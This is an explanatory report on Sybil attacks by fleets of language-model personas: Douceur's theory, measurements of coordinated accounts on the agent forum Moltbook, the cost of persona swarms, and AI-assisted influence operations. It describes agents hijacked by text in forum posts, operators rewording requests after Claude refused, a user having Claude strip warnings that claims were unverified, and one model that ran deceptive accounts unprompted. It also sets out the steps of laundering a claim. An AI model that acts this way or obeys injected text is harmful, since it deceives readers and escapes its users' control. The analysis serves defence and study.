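# Sybil attacks and manufactured consensus in forums populated by language model agents

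## What is a Sybil attack, and why are forums of AI agents exposed to it?

In a Sybil attack, one operator presents many identities to a system that treats each as a separate participant. For example, in an online thread about whether a piece of software is safe to install, forty accounts might reply that they have used it for months without trouble. Their names and styles differ, and two of them quarrel over a detail, but one person controls all forty. A reader who counts the replies finds forty reports, but they reflect at most one person's experience, and the operator may never have installed the software.

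The operator in such a case can be a person, an organisation or a model. Each of the forty is a fake account (also called a Sybil or a sockpuppet), because it poses as an independent participant while its operator also controls others in the same discussion. The false impression of agreement they create is called manufactured consensus. People did this by hand long before AI. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write for all forty accounts, and they increasingly make up the audience too. An agent is a program that uses a language model to read, post and act over many steps with little or no human input. An agent forum is any discussion space where a large share of the participants are agents, whether or not people also take part.

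### Why strangers cannot prove that they are distinct

John Douceur, then at Microsoft Research, introduced the term in 2002 in *The Sybil Attack*. The paper deals with peer-to-peer systems, in which many computers share work without a central server. Such systems often protect a file by keeping copies on several machines. If a file's three copies are all on one machine that uses three names, a single failure destroys them all. A forum has a similar weakness, because one participant using several names can make a single opinion look like several independent ones.

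Douceur distinguishes an entity, the actual participant, from an identity, the name that participant uses across messages. A cryptographic key works as an identity because it shows that today's message comes from the same holder as yesterday's, but one holder can make a thousand keys. Douceur asks whether a participant can tell that two unfamiliar identities belong to different entities when no trusted authority vouches for them. His model favors the defender by assuming that every message arrives within a bounded time and that nobody can jam the network or break the encryption, so an attack that succeeds in the model should be at least as easy on a real network.

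Without an authority, a participant can test newcomers directly. Two strangers can show that they are two only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, which means that the test has to consume a limited resource. Douceur describes three versions:

- **Communication:** accept only the identities that reply within a short time window.
- **Storage:** send each identity a large block of data that it cannot compress, then ask for small excerpts to check that it still holds the block.
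- **Computation:** set each identity a puzzle that takes many attempts to solve and one step to check. The usual puzzle asks for an input that a scrambling function turns into an output ending in *n* zeros, and each additional zero doubles the expected work.

Passing such a test shows that somebody used the resource, but not who, which leads to Douceur's first result. Because the test must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, an attacker with *r* times that participant's resources can pass it about *r* times and appear as *r* identities. If the weakest honest participant has a phone and the attacker has the computing power of 500 phones, the attacker can appear as about 500 identities. A resource test can hold the attacker to that number, but the limit is useful only where participants have roughly equal resources.

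Even this limit holds only if the tester checks everyone at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can solve the puzzle for one identity, then use the same processor for the next, and so on indefinitely. Testing storage instead partly avoids this problem, because the tester can keep asking for fresh excerpts of the stored data and expel any identity that no longer has it. But honest participants must then give up most of their storage for as long as the checks continue.

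The alternative is to accept any newcomer whom *q* already accepted identities vouch for. Douceur shows that this fails if there are at least *q* attackers, or if a smaller group has enough resources to get *q* identities accepted. Those identities can then vouch for as many more as the attackers like. With *q* set at 10, three attackers need the combined resources of 13 minimal participants. The extra three allow for rounding, since an attacker with 2.9 times the minimum can pass as only two identities.

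The other failure can occur when honest participants test newcomers at different times. An attacker with only the minimum resources can then show one name to one group of *q* participants and another name to the next group. With 1,000 honest participants and *q* at 10, the attacker can get 100 identities accepted. A system designed to survive when a third of its identities are hostile would then survive only if no more than one entity in 300 were hostile.

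Douceur concludes that without a "logically centralized authority" to certify that each identity belongs to a different entity, Sybil attacks are always possible except under conditions he considers unrealistic at scale. Participants must have nearly equal resources, all of them must test all identities simultaneously, and the number of vouchers required for an identity must exceed the number of attackers in the whole system. The authority can be implicit. A system that recognises machines by their internet addresses relies on whoever allocates the addresses, and an unrelated change to how addresses work can remove the protection. By the same reasoning, a forum that asks for a phone number relies on phone companies to certify identities.

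The proof shows that an attacker can obtain extra identities, but not that there will always be enough of them to matter. Nor does it guarantee that a central authority will be honest or competent. Much of the practical debate about defences concerns how many extra identities an attacker can get and how much each one is worth.

### What operators want from the accounts

The thread about the software is a case of faked agreement. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, notes that the attack can distort any process that uses the number of agents as a signal. Ranking by votes is one such process, and an assistant that summarises what users think of a product would be another. Agreement is evidence only if the voices are independent, and the operator fakes that independence.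 *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes the same message appearing in several unconnected communities while the accounts like one another's posts, so that each community thinks others have reached the view on their own.

Flooding can work even if nobody believes the messages. In its crudest form, somebody creates so many agents that they use up storage or bandwidth and legitimate users lose the service. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists this among the threats to agent identity systems. In a discussion, the scarce resource is more often attention. Schroeder and colleagues warn that thousands of personas could harass a journalist or an academic until the target withdraws from public life. A persona here is the name, biography, style and opinions that a model is told to maintain on one account. An operator can also steer a discussion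 more gently by having accounts repeatedly raise one topic and answer each other until they push other topics out of view.

Claim laundering means passing a claim through several controlled or careless sources until it looks independently confirmed. It can take very few accounts. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks up the reputation of a stranger, D, before deciding whether to do business with it. Identities A, B and C have all reported good dealings with D, but one agent controls all four. The reports are worthless as evidence, but together they look like a track record and may obscure a warning from a real customer. A limit on how often accounts may post would slow a flood of posts, but it would not stop three accounts from building up a false reputation over several months.

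### Where the attack takes place

Some forums exist for agents alone. The best known is Moltbook, a site modelled on Reddit that passed 1.5 million accounts about two weeks after its launch. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) reports that those accounts traced back to only about 17,000 people. Agents sometimes mistake text they read for instructions, so an operator's posts may not only persuade other people's agents but also take control of them and make them repeat the operator's message.

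Schroeder and colleagues are concerned with ordinary social networks, where the audience is human and AI personas mix with real users. Each persona has to pass for a person, so the operator must give it a plausible history, appropriate slang and irregular hours of activity.

A closed group is a handful of agents that a company or research team sets up to debate a question and settle on an answer. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) simulates one as a group chat among named characters. The experimenters assign some of them a position to defend and tell them to back anyone who leans towards it, while the benign agents, those that the attacker does not control, are told only to talk naturally. Outsiders usually cannot register in such a group, so a real attacker would have to take over agents that are already members. Reid and colleagues count this as a Sybil attack too, because the group goes on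 treating the captured agents as separate voices. A few agents matter much more in a closed group, since two make up a third of a group of six but a negligible share of the accounts on Moltbook.

### What language models change

For most of the internet's history, operators of fake accounts had to choose between scale and quality. Simple bots were cheap, but they repeated themselves, and detection systems caught them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. People could hold a conversation, but they had to be paid and could work only so many hours a day. In Douceur's terms, ordinary conversation worked as a rough resource test, because it took human hours and operators were mostly limited to the hours they could pay for.

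Language models remove much of that limit. Schroeder and colleagues describe swarms of accounts that keep persistent identities and memories, vary their tone and content, adapt to replies and stay active around the clock with little supervision. Memory makes the deception more convincing, because an account that mentions a sick dog in March and again in June seems to belong to a real person. The article is a forecast by 22 researchers, and the harms it describes depend on how platforms are designed and run. The drop in cost, however, can be calculated.

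Suppose an operator runs 1,000 personas that each post ten short comments a day, or 300,000 comments in a 30-day month. Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts the average token at about three quarters of an English word and the average web page at about 2,500 tokens. Suppose the model reads 4,000 tokens for each comment, with 2,500 for a page of discussion and 1,500 for the persona's biography and its memory of earlier conversations. Suppose it also writes 400 tokens, of which 80 make up a 60-word comment and the rest is unseen reasoning that the operator still pays for. In a month, the model then reads 1.2 billion tokens and writes 120 million.

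Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page lists the small model, released in October 2026, at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written for prompts of this length. At those prices, the reading costs $120 and the writing $60. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna launched at the same price in September.

If people earning $5 an hour did this work instead, and needed three minutes to read the page and write each comment, it would take 15,000 hours a month, or about 94 people working full time.

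| Who or what writes the comments | Price per million tokens, read / written | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $180 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $3,600 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $18,000 |
| People at $5 an hour | none | $75,000 |

With a small model, each persona costs 18 cents a month, and the whole operation costs about a four-hundredth of the human wage bill. The model would still be far cheaper than human workers even if the assumptions were off by a wide margin. Doubling the amount of reading adds $120. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, found that the model splits the same text into about 1.25 times as many tokens as its predecessor, which would raise the bill to $225 if it applied to every token in the estimate. Human workers would still cost $25,000 if they needed only one minute per comment. Prices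 are also changing quickly. The same comments would have cost $1,920 at the $1 and $6 prices that OpenAI announced for the previous Luna model in June 2026, which Willison also recorded.

The calculation covers only the cost of generating text. An attacker must also register accounts, obtain phone numbers and network addresses, run the software, and replace accounts that the forum bans. Cheaper tokens do not reduce those costs, so they are the ones a forum has to raise if it wants to make an attack more expensive. Cheap text also does not guarantee an audience. Schroeder and colleagues recall that when Russia's Internet Research Agency ran its human-operated campaign on Twitter in 2016, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this partly to the limits of human labour. Better software may overcome those limits,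 but the accounts would still need followers.

### When a fleet of agents is legitimate

A user with thirty accounts is suspect on a forum for people, but on a forum for agents the number is very weak evidence of abuse, because people routinely copy agents to get more work done. One owner may legitimately use one agent to sort mail, another to write code, and a dozen to answer customers. Schroeder and colleagues accept that personal AI tools could help people who lack the time or language skills take part in civic debate, provided that the tools are clearly disclosed and impersonate nobody.

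A fleet becomes deceptive when its accounts pass as independent participants in the same discussion. A practical test is whether readers would draw a different conclusion if they learned that the accounts had one operator. Readers of the forty reports about the software plainly would, but customers of a shop whose three labelled agents answer questions about three different products would not. The case is less clear when two of one owner's agents come across the same post and both vote for it, with neither having any record of the other. The count is then one too high, although nobody meant to deceive. Agents that belong to different owners may also agree because they run on the same model. Their agreement is then weaker evidence, but it is not a Sybil attack because no single operator controls them.

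Examining accounts one at a time will not separate the honest fleet from the deceptive one. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* describes a Sybil swarm as a set of "individually-valid agent identities". Each identity's credentials can be valid, and the deception lies in hiding the connection between the identities. Giving newcomers very little influence offers only limited protection. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together. The protocol gives every new identity the same minimal weight, so an attacker's influence grows at most in proportion to the number of identities. The paper also notes that creating another agent identity costs almost nothing, and that several thousand new identities can together outweigh well-established members. At 18 cents each, 10,000 talking personas would cost $1,800 a month.

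Checks on people can rely on each person having one body, with one face and usually one set of official papers. An agent has no body, and proof of personhood, which ties an account to a distinct living human, can at most establish something about the agent's owner. That leaves the certifying authority that Douceur thought necessary, and whether one exists depends on the setting. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments without a central authority. In the first two, somebody can issue identities and require their use. On the open internet, there may be nobody with the standing to do so across so many agents and jurisdictions. A commercial platform can give credentials to its own agents but has no incentive to give them to anyone else's, and an agent that its owner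 hosts at home has no comparable issuer.

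## What happened when AI agents got their own social network?

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum for AI agents to post, comment and vote while people watched. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026). Some appeared to found a religion, others debated whether they were conscious or declared humanity obsolete, and screenshots of their posts made international headlines. Researchers began archiving the site almost as soon as it opened, so it has become the best-measured agent forum. At first, it did very little to stop one operator from posing as many participants.

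### How agents join and post

Agents on Moltbook post in topic communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts and vote for those they like. Votes raise an agent's karma, a public reputation score, and help decide which posts reach the top of the "hot" feed.

An agent registers through the site's API and receives a secret key, which it uses to post. The owner claims the agent by publishing a message from an X account, according to Wikipedia's *Moltbook* entry. In Douceur's terms, the site relied on X to certify that owners were distinct.

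The agents typically run on OpenClaw, open-source software that gives an agent a lasting identity and a schedule. One file describes the agent's personality, and another, which Moltbook supplies, explains how to use the site. A timer called a heartbeat wakes the agent at regular intervals to read the feed and decide whether to post or comment. Li puts the minimum interval at four hours, while The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* gives a default of 30 minutes. Owners can also tell their agents to post at any moment and dictate the exact words, and these posts look the same as ones the agents wrote unprompted.

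Even unprompted agents can seem to agree for reasons unrelated to their own judgement. Before a shutdown in early February, 17.2% of the content in Li's data used phrases such as "my human" for an agent's owner. Moltbook's instruction file had included a suggestion that agents share something they had "helped your human with today", which could explain what looked like a shared culture.

### 1.5 million agents, 17,000 owners

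A security failure revealed that about 17,000 people owned Moltbook's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers found the site's entire database open to anyone who looked at the code of its web pages. The site did not limit how fast a person could register agents, so a simple program could have created millions. It also did not check that an "agent" was an AI, so a person could post as one with an ordinary web request.

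The open database also let anyone take over any agent or rewrite any post. Wiz reported the problem on the evening of 31 January, and the site closed the last gap about three hours later. Votes, karma and posts from before then are therefore poor evidence of what any agent did.

But the 88-to-1 ratio counts registrations, and most registered agents never spoke. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) covers the site's first 30 days and includes 11,874 agents and 9,019 linked X accounts. The founder's X account had 2,328 agents, and no other had more than four. So a typical owner in the discussions had one visible agent. An operator who wanted to run many agents covertly would have needed several X accounts, which may not have been hard to get. Of the 18,651 owner accounts that Li examined, 31% had no followers, though some of those may belong to ordinary people who joined X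 just to claim an agent.

Mukherjee and colleagues explain the founder's 2,328 agents as accounts for maintenance and testing, but that doesn't easily explain why, in their data, all ten of the agents whose posts drew the most discussion carry the founder's handle. The ten may have a single owner, but a faulty ownership record would explain the shared handle equally well.

### Can posting times show who is in control?

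Li used the heartbeat to estimate how many agents were acting on their own. An agent that posts on a timer should leave fairly even gaps between posts, and a person who prompts an agent whenever the mood strikes should leave uneven ones. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

CV = *s* / *m*

Here *m* is the mean gap between an account's posts and *s* is the standard deviation of those gaps. Suppose one agent's gaps are 4, 4, 4 and 6 hours. The mean is 4.5 hours and the standard deviation is 1 hour, so the CV is 0.22. Another agent's gaps are 1, 1, 1 and 17 hours, with a mean of 5 hours and a standard deviation of 8, so its CV is 1.6. Dividing by the mean lets us compare agents that post hourly with agents that post daily.

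The data cover 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents, from the launch to 10 February. Li calculated the CV from posts alone, because an agent may comment immediately when somebody mentions it. Only 9,838 accounts had the required minimum of five posts, so the other 82% could not be classified.

| CV of posting gaps | Li's reading | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
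| 0.5 to 1.0 | unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

None of the six themes that made Moltbook famous, including the religion and the hostility to humans, began with an account classified as autonomous. Three began with irregular accounts, one with an account classified as unclear, and two with accounts that had posted too little to classify. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* also reports that people staged a viral post in which an agent seemed to rally others to invent a secret language.

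The percentages are much less certain than the general finding that people were steering many of the agents. An earlier version of the analysis, with fewer days of data and a minimum of three posts, put 26.5% of accounts in the autonomous group and 36.8% in the human-influenced one. Classifying agents by timing can also produce errors in both directions. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time. Its CV is then about √(1 − *p*), or 0.71 if it posts half the times it wakes. It would have to post more than three quarters of the times it wakes to count as autonomous, so the unclear group probably included many agents that nobody was prompting.

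Some of the regular accounts may not have been agents on a heartbeat. They posted a median of 11.3 times a day, and a four-hour cycle allows only six posts unless the agent posts several times per heartbeat. A shorter heartbeat would explain the higher rate, but so would a crude script on a timer.

Li claims in the abstract that the timing of posts agrees with independent signals from their content and from owners' profiles, but the association in the final analysis was only 0.04, on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means perfect. The main evidence that timing tracks human control is therefore the shutdown. When Moltbook went offline over the open database, it reset every agent's key, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reasoned that owners who were actively prompting their agents would reconnect them first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart,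 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

This test has several problems. The 36.9% matches the earlier, smaller sample, and the overall share in the final sample is 54.8%, which weakens the contrast. Li also says regular accounts rose between 3 and 6 February because scheduled agents needed no reconfiguration and came back before the humans, which is the opposite of the reasoning behind the test. The length of the shutdown is also uncertain, because Li gives it as 44 hours, but the stated start and end, 31 January at 17:35 and 3 February at 13:25, are 68 hours apart.

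More seriously, the shutdown can make a regular agent look irregular. An agent that posts every four hours, ten times in a row, then stops for 44 hours and posts again has a CV of 1.6, well inside the human-influenced range, although nobody prompted it. Li describes removing only gaps shorter than one second. Unless the analysis also excluded the shutdown, accounts that were active both before and after it would tend to score high, while the many accounts that joined afterwards would not. That would produce some of the reported difference even if timing were unrelated to human control.

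Other evidence points the same way as Li's. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports that activity peaks during American and European business hours, which suggests that people were running many of the agents interactively, though it could also mean that owners switched off their computers at night. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes that it is hard to tell from public traces alone how far Moltbook's agents acted on their own decisions.

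The method has a more basic limit for Sybil attacks, because it tests whether a person was prompting an account, not whether the same person ran other accounts. A hundred agents with one owner would all count as autonomous if their heartbeats were undisturbed. An operator could also pass the test by scheduling prompts evenly, and how well timing evidence holds up against such adaptation is a broader question about detection.

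### Four accounts wrote a third of the comments

Comparing accounts gave a more direct sign of a common operator. Four accounts (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of the comments Li collected up to 5 February. Almost all of the comments with a readable timestamp were posted that day. The accounts concentrated on new posts with few votes and commented an average of about 12 minutes after a post appeared, compared with 2.4 hours for other commenters. The same four accounts also wrote 96,867 of the 345,580 comments (28%) in Zhang and colleagues' separate archive.

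On 877 posts, at least two of the four accounts commented. The median gap between different accounts' comments on the same post was 12 seconds, and three quarters of the gaps were under a minute. Li also reports "sub-second" posting, which refers to gaps of a tenth of a second or less between successive comments in a later phase, when the accounts were posting in batches.

Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts. That is plausible, but independent programs monitoring the same list of new posts could also comment within seconds of each other. Fast replies were common on Moltbook, where Zhang and colleagues found that the median first comment came 16 seconds after the post. The four accounts' comments were also more varied than those of ordinary commenters, which Li accepts as evidence against a single operator. This evidence is weak either way, since a language model can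 easily vary its wording.

After 5 February, the four accounts' share of comments fell from 32.1% to 0.5%. Li says they stopped being active but does not establish whether the platform intervened or the operator gave up. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because Li collected every comment up to 5 February but afterwards mainly those on busy posts, and the four accounts had favoured posts that hardly anyone had noticed. Other accounts soon replaced some of the volume, including ClaudeOpenBot, which wrote 8,337 comments in about ten hours.

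Three of the four highest-scoring posts in Zhang and colleagues' archive came from SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan, and all three urged agents to free themselves from human control. SlimeZone's post scored 730,708, about 27 times the number of agents in the archive. If each account had one vote, nearly half of the 1.5 million registered agents would have had to vote for it. An agent had publicly described a flaw in the voting system, but nobody has shown that the flaw produced these scores. Whatever the cause, agents could not use the scores to judge what others thought.

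### Does coordinated activity win attention?

Mukherjee and colleagues tried to measure whether coordinated posts gained visibility. They define a coordination episode, by default, as at least five different agents commenting or voting on the same item within ten minutes, soon after the item appears. They merge overlapping windows into one episode. The typical episode around a post involved about nine agents and lasted four minutes.

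They then compared each coordinated post with others from the same submolt and about the same time, matched on factors such as the author's activity. The coordinated posts received 506% more comments and votes in their first five days. They also appeared 243% more often in the snapshots of the site's feeds that the crawler took about twice a day.

| Setting | Cases | Extra early engagement | Extra appearances in feeds |
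|---|---|---|---|
| Default: 5 agents in 10 minutes | 5,479 | 506% | 243% |
| 7 agents in 10 minutes | 2,058 | 352% | 102% |
| Default, without accounts linked to the platform | 2,375 | 365% | 105% |

The default gives the largest effect of the six combinations of *k* and Δ that the authors tried. The lift is substantial in all six, but much of the engagement figure follows from how coordination is defined. A post counts as coordinated only if several agents respond to it quickly, and those responses also count towards its engagement. More than half the posts in Zhang and colleagues' archive had no comments at all, so almost any group of posts with five quick responses each would show engagement well above the average.

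The feed figure avoids some of this circularity, but it doesn't establish cause. An interesting post can attract quick responses and a high ranking without an operator's help. Mukherjee and colleagues call the result an association, not an estimate of what coordination causes. They also warn that their labels are weak. No person checked the labels, which combine bursts of activity with the site's own spam flags, and those flags may be late, incomplete or wrong. On a forum where thousands of agents run on timers and read the same feed, five of them could easily respond to a post within ten minutes without sharing an operator.

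### Clusters of linked accounts

Zhang and colleagues looked for four signs that accounts shared an operator: identical text under different names, activity at the same times, names that differ only by a number, and accounts that reply to themselves. They found at least one sign in 3,734 of about 27,270 agents (13.7%) and concluded that each of these agents belonged to a coordinated campaign.

One cluster had 141 names of the form "coalition_node" followed by a number. Two other accounts, VoiceOfContext and FaithfulWitness, were active together in 61 of the 64 ten-minute windows in which either was active. In the largest operation, 136 accounts posted the same short block of code 2,411 times to create units of a cryptocurrency token called CLAW.

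But one in seven is a rough figure. An account that replies to itself is not necessarily working with any other. The CLAW posts had to follow a fixed format, so separate owners who wanted the token could have posted identical text. Numbered names suggest a common owner, but readers can see this too and are unlikely to think coalition_node_001 and coalition_node_002 are unrelated. Only 20 agents showed three or more of the signs. The figure could also be too low, because a careful operator would avoid all four signs, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss more sophisticated coordination. The estimate also depends heavily on the rule used. Li used a looser one, which ignored name endings such as "bot" and "gpt" as well as numbers, and placed 31% of agents in clusters.

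The Decoder reports that security researchers at Zenity Labs ran several accounts, easily getting around a rule of one agent per person, and used them to promote posts that linked to a harmless website of their own. Within a week, more than 1,000 distinct agent installations in over 70 countries had visited the site. The researchers stopped there, but a malicious site could have given the agents instructions. Unlike the studies of public data, this test involved accounts known to belong to a single team. It does not show how much the extra accounts helped, because the team did not report a comparison with a single account.

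### Moltbook since its first weeks

Li wrote in February that Moltbook had largely wound down by the 6th, but agents kept posting. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) uses 2.36 million posts by 174,458 agents from January to March. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October) analyses more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents.

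Meta, which was interested in Moltbook's "always-on directory" of agents, bought the site in March 2026. At the time, Moltbook claimed 2.8 million agents, of which owners had verified just under 200,000 through X, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just snapped up Moltbook, the ‘Reddit for AI’*. Days later, new terms of service made users responsible for whatever their agents do, Digital Today reported. Moltbook had already introduced a reverse CAPTCHA in February, a test meant to admit software and keep people out. The test addresses one of the gaps that Wiz found, but not the Sybil problem, because every agent in a fleet can pass it.

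*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), an August comparison of Moltbook with Reddit, found that most exchanges on Moltbook were one-way, with agents commenting on posts but rarely getting a response. In Zhang and colleagues' earlier data, 89% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and about half were exact copies of other comments. With so little back-and-forth, a false claim is less likely to be challenged, and readers have little besides comment and vote counts to judge it by.

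Other agent forums have opened with even fewer checks. In August 2026 the writer Howard Rheingold shared a link to one called 1F916, after the code for the robot emoji. According to the site's welcome text, which Rheingold (2026) reproduced, it has no login or accounts, and "the key is the citizen". Anyone who can generate a thousand cryptographic keys can therefore take part as a thousand separate members.

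## Who runs fleets of AI personas, and how do they make a claim look confirmed?

The studies of Moltbook could rarely establish who ran a group of accounts. Investigators know more about operators on ordinary social networks and news sites, partly because many of these operators now write their material with commercial language models, and the companies that run the models can see their customers' requests. The known operators include advertising agencies, state broadcasters, propaganda institutes and one person in Bangladesh with a program called "fake_news_3.py". In one case from July 2026, the operator was itself a model that nobody had told to deceive anyone.

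### What a swarm adds to a botnet

A botnet is a network of automated accounts under one operator. It typically repeats a message on a fixed schedule so that a platform's ranking software counts the repetition as popularity. Schroeder and colleagues, who warned about swarms in *Science* in January 2026, say swarms differ from these older networks because their agents have memory, vary their wording, adapt quickly and need little supervision. A swarm's agents also share a goal and can operate on several platforms.

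An operator with these abilities could use a swarm to map who follows whom, pick out a community that seems receptive, and address it in its own slang. The swarm could also run huge numbers of small A/B tests, which show two versions of a message to different people, and pass the version that does better to every persona.

Schroeder and colleagues treat it as documented that deepfakes appeared in several countries' 2024 election campaigns and that language models have shifted firmly held beliefs in laboratory settings. They call the wider harms to democracy that they expect "conditional claims". They cite no measured case of a swarm that slowly changed a community's norms, or that wore down trust in courts and election officials until emergency rule seemed acceptable.

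Part of the forecast came true within the year. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026), in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had released hundreds of agents built on freely downloadable Chinese models. According to the US officials and security researchers they spoke to, the agents opened their own networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false political posts. The agents handled every stage of the campaigns, but the results were crude. This is evidence that the agents worked across platforms with little human oversight, but not that they learned from their audience, the ability that would most improve a campaign over time.

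Simulations do not yet provide much evidence of how people would respond to a large campaign. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 agents and recorded shifts in the simulated population's beliefs. The experimenter configures those beliefs as variables, so the results mainly show that the software can run and trace a campaign of that size.

### What the company behind a model can see

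A social network usually notices an influence operation once its posts are circulating, but the company that runs the model may see it earlier, while the operator is still choosing targets, inventing biographies and drafting articles. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company found among its customers and shut down. An analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations says AI labs also see operators drafting performance reviews that boast of their campaigns. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president, and then to help decide which staff to fire.

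Anthropic cannot see what happens to the material after it goes online, so it depends on outside researchers and data from other platforms to learn whether anybody read it. It also sees only its own customers' activity. No provider could watch the campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues describe, because the operators ran downloaded models and had mostly turned off the safeguards. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they cannot show how common such operations are.

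Anthropic traced one of the nine to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, which ran about 70 invented news sites. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts commented on the articles and shared them. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalism, adding a political slant for each national audience. The network's politics also changed depending on who was paying. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of nonexistent journalists.

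Another operation sold election manipulation in Malaysia as a service. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The platform used census data and millions of voter records to find divisive issues in each of the country's 222 parliamentary constituencies. It also managed about 1,000 fake X accounts. The operator warmed up each account with ordinary activity before using it, and customers could set how many artificial views a post or politician should receive. When Claude refused a request, the operator tried again in blander language.

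The third case involved Russian state media rather than invented personas. Four people used Claude to write and edit headlines, scripts and articles in several languages for outlets including Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT. One of them, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, had stories repeated across a chain of Russian and Moldovan outlets. In Douceur's terms, these outlets were many identities vouching for one entity's claim, so the repetition added no new evidence.

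OpenAI found similar methods among its own users. Its October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers a Russian and an Iranian operation that hid behind invented journalists and a fake think tank. The Iranian operation also posted comments in bulk.

### How far the operations spread

Anthropic rates most of these cases on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, a researcher of influence operations, published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. It has six categories:

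1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several platforms without winning over new communities, or several communities on one platform.
3. It spreads among several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media outside the operation pick it up.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or calls for violence.

| Operation | What it ran | Category | Audience that Anthropic found |
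|---|---|---|---|
| French agency | About 70 news sites, 70 matching X accounts, over 250 commenting accounts | Two | Little visible engagement |
| Malaysian platform | About 1,000 X accounts and a fake news site | Two | No sign of spread into real communities |
| One person in Bangladesh | 29 Claude accounts and an automated video pipeline | Three | No sign of an audience beyond the channels that carried the videos |
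| Three Iranian institutions | Personas and content for more than 100 channels | Three | Sympathetic channels carried the material |
| Radio station in the Central African Republic | Daily FM broadcasts and Telegram channels | Four | Local news outlets carried the material |
| Russian state media | Four Claude users supplying established outlets | None given | From about 2,000 views on Telegram to live broadcasts |

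The ratings show where content spread, not whether anyone believed it, and the boundaries between categories are hard to apply. The Bangladeshi operation rates one category higher than the Malaysian one because its videos appeared on several channels and platforms, although Anthropic found no wider audience for either. Numbers from the operators are even less reliable. The Malaysian platform's dashboard showed millions of likes or views for one official's account, but the company was selling those figures to its customers and had a strong incentive to inflate them.

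The table also shows that reach depended little on the number of accounts. A thousand fake accounts stayed in Category Two, while one radio station reached Category Four because it already had listeners.

### How to launder a claim

Suppose a state news agency quotes an unnamed official as saying that a presidential candidate in a neighbouring country has a secret bank account, and an operator wants people in that country to believe it. Few of them would trust the agency on this subject, so the operator first removes its name. Malaysia Pulse, the news site attached to the Malaysian platform, did this with articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, including Sputnik and Xinhua, and presented them as its own independent reporting.

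Next, the operators remove signs of doubt, so "an official alleges" becomes "records show". In one of the Russian state-media cases, Claude marked several claims as unverified, and the user told it to delete the warnings and state everything as fact.

The operator then has a model rewrite the story for each outlet, perhaps as a short news item, an angry column or a report for businesspeople. The French network gave the same story opposite political slants for different audiences. It did not always disguise the copies, although a more careful rewrite would have cost almost nothing. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

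Once the versions are online, each can be used to confirm the others. The former Sputnik Moldova editor's articles went out on the outlet's Telegram channel and on RIA Novosti, and other outlets echoed them until the story appeared to have several sources. Fake accounts can help by sharing the links and discussing the story as though everyone already knew about it.

Finally, a search tool or an agent collects the versions. When asked whether the candidate has a secret account, it finds five outlets that agree and no mention of the state agency, so it may answer that several outlets have reported that the account exists. If an agent posts that answer on a forum, the next agent can cite the post. By then, most of those repeating the claim may have no connection to the operator and no intent to deceive.

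Each report that seems independent makes a story more believable. Suppose a reader starts with odds of 20 to 1 against the story, and an outlet of this kind is three times as likely to publish it if it is true as if it is false. One report multiplies the odds in its favour by 3, which raises the probability to about 13%. Five independent reports multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, which raises it to about 92%. But if all five came from the same official, they should count roughly as one, and the probability should still be about 13%. By hiding the common source, the operator makes the reader about 79 percentage points more confident than the evidence justifies.

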